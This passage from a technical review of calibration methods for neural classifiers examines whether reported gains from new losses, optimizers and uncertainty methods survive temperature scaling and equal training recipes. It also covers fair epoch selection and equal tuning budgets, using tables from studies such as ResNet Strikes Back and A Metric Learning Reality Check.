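where τ controls how sharp the bins are. The resulting "soft-binned" ECE has useful gradients and can serve as a penalty during training.

The s-AvUC loss instead divides predictions by whether they are right and, with a gradual boundary, by whether the network is sure of them:

s-AvUC = ln[1 + (unsure and right + sure and wrong) / (sure and right + unsure and wrong)]

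Each term in the fraction is a weighted count. The loss falls as the network's confidence rises on correct predictions and drops on incorrect ones.

Karandikar and colleagues reported that soft calibration losses reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 by 82% compared with cross-entropy, with a 0.7% relative drop in accuracy. Compared with a recalibrated baseline, the reduction was still 70%. These percentages imply that recalibration removed only about 40% of the baseline's ECE.

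Horowitz and Gal's results look very different. On CIFAR-100 before scaling, s-AvUC had an ECE of 5.83% with the ResNet-50 and 7.03% with the WideResNet, compared with 5.90% and 8.19% for cross-entropy. With the ResNet-50, temperature scaling cut cross-entropy's ECE by 73% to 1.61%, below s-AvUC's 1.88%. The two methods' NLLs after scaling were almost identical, at 0.849 and 0.848.

The retest does not refute the original claim, because the two papers measured and trained differently. Karandikar and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions and squared the gaps before averaging, which gives more weight to large gaps. Horowitz and Gal used equal-width bins and absolute gaps. They also trained on batches of 128 images instead of 512, which makes any calibration penalty computed from a single batch noisier.

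The rule for choosing settings may matter most. Horowitz and Gal chose by NLL, which can favor a weaker penalty than ECE would. When they selected NeSCal's settings by ECE instead, on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50, its ECE fell from 3.95% to 2.47% but its NLL rose from 0.803 to 0.871. A similar trade-off could explain part of the gap between the two papers' results for s-AvUC.

On Tiny-ImageNet, s-AvUC had the highest ECE of the eight methods before scaling (6.27%) but the lowest NLL after it (1.407, against 1.442 for cross-entropy). With only three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.031, this lead is uncertain. If it is real, s-AvUC helped in some way other than improving calibration, which is what it was designed to do.

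### Evidential learning and Monte Carlo dropout on lung scans

Some methods are meant to show users why a prediction is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh, 2026) tested two of them on CT scans of lung nodules, small growths that may be malignant.

Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does so during prediction. The user runs the same scan through the network several times (20 in this study) and averages the predictions. The variation between runs estimates the uncertainty that comes from the model itself.

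Evidential learning gets an uncertainty estimate from a single run. Instead of logits for a softmax, the network produces a nonnegative amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes, from which it computes

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ/S, uncertainty = K/S

With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 40 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5 but the uncertainty is 0.024. The network can thus distinguish an unfamiliar scan from one with strong evidence for both classes. Training minimizes a squared error plus a penalty on unjustified evidence.

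Tripodi and colleagues also used these uncertainty estimates during training. At regular intervals, they gave more weight in the loss to classes for which the network's validation predictions were inaccurate and uncertain. Their baseline used focal loss, and a fourth method added Karandikar and colleagues' soft-binned ECE to that loss. The table shows ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling on the main data set of 809 nodules.

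| Architecture | Focal loss | Evidential learning | Monte Carlo dropout | Focal loss with soft-binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 → 6.1 | 8.9 → 6.0 | 11.9 → 5.2 | 10.9 → 10.9 |
| DenseNet-169 | 11.8 → 5.6 | 4.6 → 2.7 | 10.7 → 9.3 | 9.1 → 8.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.8 → 8.7 | 13.0 → 7.5 | 10.6 → 4.3 | 11.9 → 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.0 → 8.3 | 6.5 → 6.5 | 20.3 → 16.3 | 15.5 → 14.0 |
| EfficientNet | 9.9 → 5.8 | 25.6 → 20.1 | 3.9 → 2.9 | 18.4 → 18.6 |
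| Swin Transformer | 7.2 → 3.9 | 11.2 → 14.3 | 12.8 → 7.2 | 7.0 → 8.5 |
| Vision Transformer | 6.1 → 4.4 | 9.6 → 8.0 | 9.8 → 9.8 | 10.3 → 7.6 |

After scaling, Monte Carlo dropout has the lowest ECE on three architectures, evidential learning on two and the baseline on two. The baseline has the lowest average ECE across all seven, at 6.1%, followed by Monte Carlo dropout at 7.9%, evidential learning at 9.3% and the soft-binned penalty at 10.7%.

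With both temperature-scaled, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than the baseline by 15% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on ResNet-18. The paper's conclusion attributes larger reductions of 56% and 59% to dropout, but those figures compare the dropout networks before and after temperature scaling, so they measure the effect of scaling.

A lower ECE did not always mean better predictions. On EfficientNet, Monte Carlo dropout had half the baseline's ECE after scaling, but its accuracy was 75% against the baseline's 85%, and its Brier score was 0.33 against 0.21. Gains are most convincing when the Brier score and accuracy also improve. Monte Carlo dropout on ResNet-18 improved the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.19 and accuracy from 87% to 89%. Evidential learning on DenseNet-169 improved the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18 and accuracy from 86% to 90%.

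Even these gains are tentative, because the study used one fixed split with about 120 test nodules, so four percentage points of accuracy are about five nodules. With so few cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of several percent by chance. Tripodi and colleagues also fitted each temperature to minimize ECE on a similarly small validation set, which may be why scaling raised the ECE of some networks. On a second data set of 1,633 nodules, the best method again depended on the architecture, and the Vision Transformer trained with evidential learning ranked nodules no better than chance.

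### When scaling closes most of the gap

Post-hoc calibration is especially important when the baseline was not designed to produce probabilities. The Tsetlin machine, for example, is a classifier made of logical rules, such as "this pixel is dark and that one is not", which vote for or against each class. The original version has no loss function and updates its rules more often the further a class's vote total is from a target. To get a probability, users rescale the vote total to lie between 0 and 1.

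*Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026) trains the rules with an explicit loss instead. For each rule, the method calculates how the loss would change if the rule's output were reversed, and it is more likely to update the rule when that change is larger. With cross-entropy as the loss, this reduced ECE by a factor of 3 to 11 on six data sets. That comparison favors the new version, since cross-entropy rewards good probabilities and the original training method doesn't.

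Shende and colleagues therefore also calibrated both versions on held-out data. They used temperature scaling for the four data sets with one label per example and Platt scaling for the two with several labels, GoEmotions (emotions in Reddit comments) and CelebA (facial attributes). The table gives test NLL, averaged over ten seeds.

| Data set | Original, before | Cross-entropy version, before | Original, after | Cross-entropy version, after |
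|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.417 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.272 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.231 | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.283 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.601 | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.323 |
| GoEmotions | 0.513 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.111 |
| CelebA | 0.484 | 0.257 | 0.296 | 0.252 |

Calibration removed between 81% and 99% of the gap on five data sets and reversed it on MNIST. But on those five, the cross-entropy version still had better NLL, Brier score and ECE. On IMDB, FashionMNIST and AG News, even the uncalibrated cross-entropy version beat the calibrated original on all three measures.

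The lead on IMDB is the easiest to explain, because the cross-entropy version classified 88.6% of reviews correctly and the original 85.5%. Shende and colleagues did little tuning on most data sets, but on IMDB they tried twelve configurations, and the cross-entropy version was more accurate in every one. On FashionMNIST, the two versions are almost equally accurate. The remaining gap of 0.013 there could be leftover calibration error, which a more flexible calibrator might remove.

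A gain can also appear only after recalibration. On GoEmotions, Shende and colleagues tried a third version with an asymmetric loss, which gives less weight to the many emotions that a comment does not express. Its raw probabilities were poor, with an NLL of 0.340 against 0.118 for cross-entropy. After Platt scaling, its NLL was 0.106, the lowest of the three versions, and it was also much better at finding the emotions that annotators had marked.

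## Matching the training recipe

If a method still leads after every network gets its own temperature, the lead may come from a difference in training recipes rather than from the method's loss. A training recipe is everything about training except the method under test. It affects refinement error as well as calibration, and recalibrating a network's outputs cannot make up for worse refinement. To rule out this explanation, the researcher has to retrain the baseline with the recipe used for the new loss.

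### Where recipes differ

| Part of the recipe | A mismatch that looks like an effect of the loss |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The new loss trains a ResNet-50, while the baseline's figures come from an older network. |
| Pretrained weights | The new network starts from weights learned on ImageNet, the baseline from random ones. |
| Augmentation | Only the new network sees randomly resized crops or Mixup images. |
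| Optimizer | The researcher picked the learning rate that suits the new loss and reused it for the baseline. |
| Weight decay | The new network has stronger weight decay, which can keep its logits smaller. |
| Number of epochs | The baseline trains so long that it becomes overconfident, or stops before it separates the classes well. |
| Data held back | The new network also trains on the images that the baseline needs for fitting its temperature. |
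| Compute at test time | The new method averages ten predictions per image, and the baseline makes one. |

A difference in weight decay between two classifiers may mainly affect how confident their predictions are overall, which temperature scaling corrects. Differences in architecture, pretrained weights and augmentation change how well a network separates the classes, so their effects remain after temperature scaling.

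Train-time methods need no calibration set, so it's easy to overlook the data that the baseline holds back for calibration. Suppose a network with the new loss trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, while the baseline trains on 45,000 and uses the other 5,000 to fit its temperature. The new network then has 11% more training data, so the comparison can show which approach makes better use of 50,000 labels, but not that the loss itself is better.

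Extra compute at test time can greatly improve results, as averaging predictions over image crops did in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments. This averaging works with any training loss.

### A new recipe for an old network

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) measured how much the training recipe alone can raise accuracy by looking for the best way to train an unchanged ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015, on ImageNet. The original recipe gave an accuracy of 75.3%, the standard version in the PyTorch library gave 76.1%, and the paper's best recipe gave 80.4%.

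That recipe ran for 600 epochs instead of 90 and changed the optimizer, the augmentation, the regularization and the loss. Longer training explains only part of the gain, because a version with 100 epochs and smaller training images still reached 78.1%. A paper that combined a new loss with such a recipe and copied its baseline from 2015 could report a gain of several points even if the loss had no effect.

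The new recipe used a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Wightman and colleagues compared it with ordinary cross-entropy at several learning rates, using a 300-epoch version of the recipe. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, with the same weight decay throughout.

| Learning rate | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
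| 0.002 | 77.37 | 78.24 |
| 0.003 | 78.22 | 79.16 |
| 0.005 | 79.18 | 79.85 |

Binary cross-entropy leads cross-entropy by 0.7 to 0.9 points when both use the same learning rate. If binary cross-entropy had the best learning rate in the table and cross-entropy the worst, it would seem to lead by 2.5 points. If the learning rates were swapped, it would seem to trail by 0.9 points.

Also giving each loss its best weight decay reduces the lead to 0.54 points. About half of that lead comes from the training targets. Mixup and a related augmentation, CutMix, combine two images into one, and the new recipe marks both classes as fully present instead of splitting a probability of 1 between them. With split targets, binary cross-entropy reached 79.57%, compared with 79.31% for ordinary cross-entropy at its best. The remaining 0.26-point gap is weak evidence for the loss itself, because each figure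 comes from a single run and this recipe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points across 100 random seeds. Wightman and colleagues draw no conclusion from the gap.

The best recipe also depends on the network. With the 300-epoch recipe developed for the ResNet-50, that network beat DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, by 79.9% to 79.6%. With a recipe developed for DeiT-S, it lost by 79.2% to 80.4%. A shared recipe can therefore favor one network over the other.

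### Fourteen methods under one recipe

In a neighboring field, a retest under equal conditions wiped out most of the reported progress. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for example so that a user can search a collection by picture. As in calibration research, many of its papers propose a new loss and report a gain over older ones. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined how these papers made their comparisons and found mismatches in most parts of the recipe:

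- One widely cited paper from 2017 used a ResNet-50 and compared it with methods that used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, the pretrained ResNet-50 already found a matching bird for 48.7% of test images, and GoogleNet for 41.1%.
- Most papers described simple random crops, but the published code of some recent ones used a stronger method that also varies the size and shape of the crop.
- Optimizers and learning rates differed from paper to paper.
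- The code for a 2019 paper froze the network's batch normalization during training. A comment in the code credits this with two points of accuracy on the bird images, but the paper does not mention it.

The old baselines were also weaker than they needed to be. Many papers copied low figures for the contrastive and triplet losses instead of running them. Some of these figures seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and triplets in each batch. It also set the triplet loss margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

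Musgrave and colleagues then trained the same pretrained network with each of 13 losses, and with one combination of a loss and a method for selecting image pairs. They used the same augmentation, batch size, optimizer and automated search for the loss settings each time. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | No metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the 14 | Worst of the 14 |
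|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 (contrastive) | 63.2 (FastAP, 2019) |
| Cars196 (cars) | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 (CosFace, 2018) | 78.5 (FastAP, 2019) |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 (ArcFace, 2019) | 71.0 (Margin, 2017) |

Many of the original papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Under equal conditions, the best newer loss improved on it by less than 5% on two data sets and not at all on the third. Some differences between losses are real, since the 95% confidence intervals mostly extend less than half a point either way, but accuracy shows no clear upward trend from 2006 to 2019.

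The retest does not show how much of the reported progress came from the recipe, because Musgrave and colleagues also equalized the search for settings and, unlike most of the original papers, did not use test data to choose among models. The shared recipe may also have lowered some losses' results. FastAP, for example, caught up with the others on the bird images when the batches held 256 images instead of 32.

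Roschewitz and colleagues' 2025 comparison of calibration losses likewise found no consistent winner after recalibration.

### Choosing the epoch

The usual way of choosing the number of epochs can favor a new loss even when every method follows the same rule. Developers commonly save the network after each epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation NLL. They call this early stopping, although they often train to the end before choosing a version.

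Calibration error and refinement error, which together make up the NLL, can reach their minimums at different epochs. Late in training, a network can grow more overconfident while still getting better at separating new images. Berta and colleagues point out that the epoch with the lowest NLL is then a compromise that minimizes neither error. Much of the calibration error at a later epoch is harmless if a temperature is fitted afterward, because the temperature corrects it.

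In an invented example, a network trained with cross-entropy and one trained with a new loss have the same refinement error at every epoch. The new loss only prevents overconfidence.

| Epoch | Refinement error, both | NLL, cross-entropy | NLL, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Early stopping by NLL keeps the cross-entropy network from epoch 100 and the new network from epoch 200. Suppose that a fitted temperature then removes all the calibration error from both, leaving the cross-entropy network with an NLL of 0.84 and the new one with 0.80. The two networks would have tied at epoch 200, so the lead of 0.04 comes entirely from when training stopped. The comparison is therefore unfair, even though it uses the same stopping rule for both networks and fits a temperature to each.

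Berta and colleagues' remedy is to choose the epoch by validation NLL after temperature scaling. After each epoch, the developer fits a temperature on the validation set and records the NLL at that temperature. The developer then keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest NLL, along with its fitted temperature.

This takes little extra computation, because Berta and colleagues find each temperature by halving an interval 30 times. They fit and score the temperature on the same validation examples, which could make the result too optimistic. A five-fold cross-validated version did no better in their experiments on tabular data.

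They tested the rule on two networks and three image data sets. They trained each combination ten times for 300 epochs and held back 10% of the training images for validation. The table shows the test NLL after temperature scaling for three ways of choosing the epoch.

| Data set and network | Lowest NLL | Highest accuracy | Lowest NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
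| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the NLL by about 0.03 for both networks, well outside the 95% confidence intervals, though accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the NLL fell by less, but the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On SVHN, the rule made almost no difference.

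A difference of 0.03 is larger than most of NeSCal's leads over its strongest rival after scaling, although those experiments used different recipes.

The size of the effect depends on the rest of the training recipe. Berta and colleagues observed that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularization change how calibration error develops during training. The opening figure of their paper shows the two minima clearly separated, but they turned off weight decay for that run to make the effect larger.

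The rule also needs enough validation data. Berta and colleagues tried it on 196 tabular data sets with boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most data sets with at least 10,000 examples, including at least 1,600 for validation. The results were noisy on smaller data sets.

The same reasoning applies to weight decay and other settings. Berta and colleagues calculate calibration and refinement error at every strength of regularization for a simplified case, logistic regression with many input features. The two minima usually lie at different strengths. Choosing the strength by refinement error and then rescaling reduced the final NLL by 2% in one typical example and by up to 25% in extreme ones. When only a few features carry much information, refinement error can reach its minimum earlier in training, or at stronger regularization, than calibration error does.

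Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that the best network before post-hoc steps is often not the best one after them. They studied temperature scaling, ensembles and weight averaging, which combines the weights saved after each epoch of one run into a single network. These reversals were most common when many training labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, a single network had its lowest test error around epoch 5, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest around epoch 60.

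Reversals also occurred when other parts of the recipe varied. Ranjan and colleagues trained networks to classify land use in satellite images, some with a constant learning rate and some with a gradually decreasing one. After 50 epochs, temperature scaling alone reversed which schedule had the lower NLL.

A comparison that reports scores after temperature scaling should also choose each network's epoch by its score after scaling. Every method has to train to the end of the schedule, because a run that halts when the unscaled NLL stops improving may end before the epoch that scores best after scaling.

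### Two optimizers that end up level

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) changes the optimizer instead of the loss. In some networks, ordinary gradient descent (SGD) can lower the training loss by scaling up all weights by the same factor, which raises confidence without changing any predicted class. The paper's method, OrthoGrad, removes the part of each layer's update that points along the layer's current weights. This is meant to make the optimizer improve the predictions themselves.

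Hedges trained a ResNet-18 with each optimizer on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, using 20 random seeds.

| | SGD | OrthoGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| NLL before scaling | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| ECE before scaling | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Fitted temperature | 2.80 | 2.66 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The difference in ECE before scaling was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The difference in temperature was clearer (p = 0.003), so OrthoGrad probably made the networks slightly less overconfident. But after scaling, the two optimizers had the same ECE and Brier score. Hedges describes OrthoGrad's gains as preserved after scaling, but none remained on these two measures. Accuracy was also equal, so there is no sign that the optimizer improved the predictions themselves.

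With a larger network and five seeds, OrthoGrad had a bigger lead, with an NLL of 0.88 against 1.05 at almost the same accuracy. These scores are from before temperature scaling, and OrthoGrad's largest logits were on average 28% smaller, so fitting a temperature might remove much of this lead too.

If a paper had compared a new loss trained with OrthoGrad to a baseline trained with SGD, readers would have attributed the lower NLL and ECE to the new loss. Temperature scaling would have shown the mistake in this experiment, but it would not do so for an optimizer that also changed accuracy. In a single pair of runs that Hedges extended from 100 epochs to 1,000, SGD reached 70.5% accuracy on clean test images and OrthoGrad reached 65.8%, so the choice of optimizer can depend on the number of epochs.

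### VOLTA's ablation and its baselines

The VOLTA paper contains both a fairly well-matched experiment and a badly mismatched one. VOLTA learns one prototype vector for each class and bases each logit on how closely the direction of an image's features matches that of the class's prototype. An earlier design added four auxiliary losses to cross-entropy. Ray and Srivastava removed them one at a time, training each variant three times on CIFAR-10 with the same data and settings.

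| Variant | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.2% | 0.0244 |
| Without margin loss | 86.1% | 0.0225 |
| Without reconstruction loss | 86.3% | 0.0235 |
| Without diversity loss | 86.3% | 0.0232 |
| Without contrastive loss | 86.4% | 0.0238 |
| Shallower encoder | 84.6% | 0.0324 |
| "No adaptive temperature" | 86.4% | 0.0072 |
| "No temperature scaling" | 85.9% | 0.0385 |

Removing any one of the losses lowered the ECE by at most 0.002. Three runs can't rule out a small benefit from each loss, but the results show no sign of one. They support Ray and Srivastava's conclusion that each auxiliary loss adds little, at least on CIFAR-10 and when the other three are kept.

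Temperature mattered far more, though the paper describes the last two variants in two incompatible ways. According to its results section, the last variant uses the similarities directly as logits. These lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes the confidence could never exceed 45%, and at 85.9% accuracy the ECE would be at least 0.4. The earlier description of the experiment fits the numbers better. In that description, the last variant keeps the temperature it learned during training and only skips the one fitted afterwards. On that reading, fitting a temperature after training lowered the ECE by 0.014. Fixing the training temperature at 1, as in the second-to-last variant, lowered it by a further 0.017.

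VOLTA no longer has the auxiliary losses in the main experiment. On CIFAR-10, it differed from the other methods in more than its pretrained features and fitted temperature.

| | VOLTA | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet images | The CIFAR-10 images |
| Trained network | Two-layer encoder and prototypes | Mostly a small network with four convolutional layers, trained from scratch |
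| Augmentation | None during training, because the features are computed once and stored | Random crops and flips |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | Up to 100, halting after 20 without improvement | Up to 80, halting after 10 without improvement |
| Temperature fitted after training | Yes | Only for the method called "temperature scaling" |

The augmentation probably favored the other methods, but the pretrained features and the fitted temperature favored VOLTA. VOLTA's ECE was 0.0100, compared with 0.0268 for the small network with a fitted temperature, which is the closest thing to a fair baseline. That gap could come from the loss, the prototypes, the pretrained features or the optimizer, and some of it could be chance. Three of the other methods add an uncertainty score to the same kind of small network and don't change its class probabilities,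 so their ECEs should be equal, but they ranged from 0.0345 to 0.0450.

In the ablation, the full VOLTA model had an ECE of 0.0244, barely below the small network's 0.0268. VOLTA's ECE was lower in the main experiment, at 0.0100, but this does not show that removing all four losses helps, because the encoder also changed.

On one data set, Tiny ImageNet, all methods received the same stored image features as input. VOLTA still had the highest accuracy, 42.5% against 39.8% for SWAG, the next best. But its ECE of 0.0257 was no longer the lowest. A classifier that measures distances in curved space reached 0.0228 without a temperature fitted after training. VOLTA's encoder and optimizer still differed from those of the other methods, so its lead in accuracy may not come from the prototypes.

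A better baseline for the CIFAR-10 experiment would take little compute. Ray and Srivastava could train the same encoder with an ordinary softmax layer on the stored ResNet-18 features, using VOLTA's optimizer and schedule, and then fit a temperature. The difference between that network and VOLTA would measure what the prototypes contribute.

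## Giving every method the same tuning effort

Two methods can share a training recipe and still be compared unfairly if the researcher tries many settings of the new loss and only one of the baseline. The best of many scores tends to be higher than a single score, even when all the settings are equally good.

### The best of sixteen tries

Suppose a baseline and a new loss have the same expected accuracy, and chance moves the score of each run with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A researcher runs the baseline once and the new loss 16 times, and reports the best of the 16. If F(v) is the probability that one score is at most v, then the probability that the best of n independent scores is at most v is F(v)ⁿ, because all n scores must be at most v. For normally distributed scores, this gives the following average leads over a single run:

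| Number of tries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the best, in points | 0 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The new loss appears to beat the baseline by about 0.53 points, even though it is no better. How much of such a lead is real depends on how the researcher picks the winner and whether the settings differ.

If the researcher picks the run with the best test score, the gain is false and would disappear on new test images. (Wang, Feng and Zhang also selected on test data, but that favored the losses that lost to cross-entropy after scaling.)

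If a researcher picks the setting with the best validation score among equivalent settings and then reports its test score, little of the validation gain carries over. Validation scores vary partly because some trained networks really are slightly better and partly because of which images are in the validation set. For normally distributed scores, the share of the lead that carries over equals the share of the variance that comes from real differences between networks. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, they make up a quarter of the variance, and about 0.13 points of the 0.53-point lead carry over to the test score. Retraining the winning setting with new random seeds removes this remaining gain too, because the settings are equivalent.

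If some settings truly perform better than others, a method that was tuned more can show a real gain that comes from the search rather than the method. In Wightman and colleagues' experiments, for example, a better learning rate alone raised cross-entropy's accuracy by almost two points. A gain like this persists with new images, new seeds and temperature scaling, so researchers can't use those checks to tell that it came from the search. They have to search as hard for the baseline's settings as for the new method's.

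### Performance as a function of the budget

Reporting only the best result hides how many tries it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score for every budget from one trial up to the number actually run. The calculation needs no extra training if the researcher drew the settings at random:

expected best of n = Σᵥ v · [F̂(v)ⁿ − F̂(v−)ⁿ]

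where the sum runs over the observed scores v, F̂(v) is the share of trials that scored at most v, and F̂(v−) is the share that scored less. Suppose that four trials reached accuracies of 70%, 72%, 74% and 78%. The expected best is 73.5% for one trial, 75.1% for two and 76.6% for four.

In one experiment, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small convolutional network on a data set of film reviews with five classes. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of fewer than ten trials, and the network did better for larger budgets. The best trial reached 39.8% accuracy for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A training run took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on different hardware, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer if the budget were measured in time instead of trials.

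"Show Your Work: Improved Reporting of Experimental Results" reports that matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, took 55 trials and 18 days of computation on a GPU. The BiDAF paper mentioned no such search. Among 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from a 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

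A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be valid if the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning that method more would not have changed the result, as Dodge and colleagues point out. A paper therefore has strong evidence for its new loss if one untuned setting of that loss beats a well-tuned baseline. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

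The curves can be misleading when they are based on few trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula above is biased downward, because it averages over draws that can contain the same trial twice, whereas a real search makes n separate draws. In the example, averaging over all pairs of different trials raises the estimate for a budget of two from 75.1% to 75.7%. In the paper's simulations with 25 trials per method, the biased formula on average ranked the wrong one of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 to 25.

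Tuning curves are still noisy after the bias is removed. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) use the same two classifiers and show two samples of 25 trials that lead to opposite conclusions about whether one classifier ever beats the other. They therefore compute a confidence band for the whole curve by putting bounds on F and raising those bounds to the nth power. With 48 trials each, the bands clearly separated two versions of the language model DeBERTa. Most papers on calibration losses train each method fewer times than that, so their tuning curves would usually show only large differences.

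### When the search space decides the ranking

Besides the number of trials in a search, the researcher chooses which settings to vary and over what range. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) showed that this choice can reverse a ranking of optimizers. Some optimizers include others as special cases. Momentum, for example, adds part of the previous step to each new one, and without that part it is plain gradient descent. Adam also divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's size plus a constant ε. If ε is very large, the divisor hardly varies and Adam behaves like momentum. A well-tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum.

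Choi and colleagues reproduced a 2017 result in which Adam had a higher test error than momentum on CIFAR-10 when they tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned ε and the amount of momentum, all four optimizers in the test reached nearly the same error. They then repeated part of a 2019 benchmark on CIFAR-100, where Adam did worse than momentum when they tuned only the learning rate but better when they tuned all the settings.

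Adam's default ε is 0.00000001, and most papers don't change it. Choi and colleagues found that the best values across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. A ResNet-50 reached its best ImageNet accuracy with a variant of Adam at ε = 9,475. A search that keeps ε at its default therefore tests a much more restricted version of the method than one that tunes it.

The same reasoning applies to calibration losses. Focal loss with γ = 0 is cross-entropy, and so is label smoothing with ε = 0 or NeSCal with λ = 0. If the search includes zero and is thorough enough, the new loss will do at least as well as cross-entropy on the validation score that guides the search. Noise will usually give it a small lead on that score, even if the loss is useless.

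Later work on optimizers for language models found the same weakness in baselines. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard choice, with ten alternatives. Many papers had reported that a new optimizer reached the same loss up to twice as fast as AdamW. But tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast.

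Some gains remain after the baseline is tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) uses the AdamW baseline from that study and reports that a new optimizer, MuonH, gives a 20–30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. This is smaller than many of the earlier claims but much better supported.

### How Socrates Loss and its rivals got their settings

The experiments in *Socrates Loss*, by Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, show how hard it is to equalize tuning in practice. The loss gives the network an additional output for "unknown" and combines it with focal loss:

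loss = −(1 − p(y))ᵞ · [t · ln p(y) + β(1 − t) · ln p(unknown)]

The target t starts at 1. After each epoch, it becomes αt + (1 − α)p, where p is the network's current probability for the true class. The factor β is positive when some wrong class has a higher probability than "unknown".

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues searched a grid of four values of γ and four of α for each combination of data set and network. According to the appendix, they also tried two batch sizes, which makes 32 configurations. For the other methods, they used the values from the original papers where the papers gave them, and otherwise searched the ranges those papers recommend.

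| Method | Configurations in the full grid |
|---|---|
| CCL-SC, which adds a contrastive loss partway through training | 270 |
| SAT, which also has an "unknown" output | 36 |
| Socrates loss | 32 |
| Focal loss | 6 |
| Brier score as a loss | 2 |

A method's published hyperparameters may not be good ones for calibration, because its designers tuned them for their own network, schedule and purpose. SAT and CCL-SC, for example, came from work on robust training and on classifiers that may decline to answer. Using published values is still a reasonable choice, since the designers know their method best and had every reason to tune it well, while a rival who retunes it may do so carelessly. It also saves a lot of computation.

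The results on the SVHN house numbers suggest that the conditions mattered. Socrates loss reached 97.3% accuracy. CCL-SC scored 19.6% in all five runs, which is what a network gets by always predicting "1", the most common digit. Focal loss averaged 66.1% with a standard deviation of 42.4 points. Three runs at about 97% and two at 19.6% would give these figures, so focal loss probably worked in three runs and collapsed in two.

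Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues note that tuning within the recommended ranges did not prevent the failures. However, none of the grids, including one with 270 configurations, varied the learning rate, which started at 0.1 for every loss. The failed runs might have worked with a lower one.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that part of Socrates loss's lead over focal loss came from tuning. On CIFAR-100 with the VGG-16 network, Socrates loss had a test ECE of 3.45% with γ = 2, and focal loss had 7.48% with γ = 1. If α = 1, the target t stays at 1, the "unknown" term drops out, and Socrates loss becomes focal loss with one unused output. With γ = 2, this version had a validation ECE of 3.37%, compared with 3.31% at the chosen α of 0.999, with almost equal accuracy.

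The simplest explanation is that focal loss needed only a different γ, but the ablation study reports 7.43% for a version that should amount to the same loss. Either that run used γ = 1 or the unused output matters more than expected. Running ordinary focal loss with γ = 2 would settle the question.

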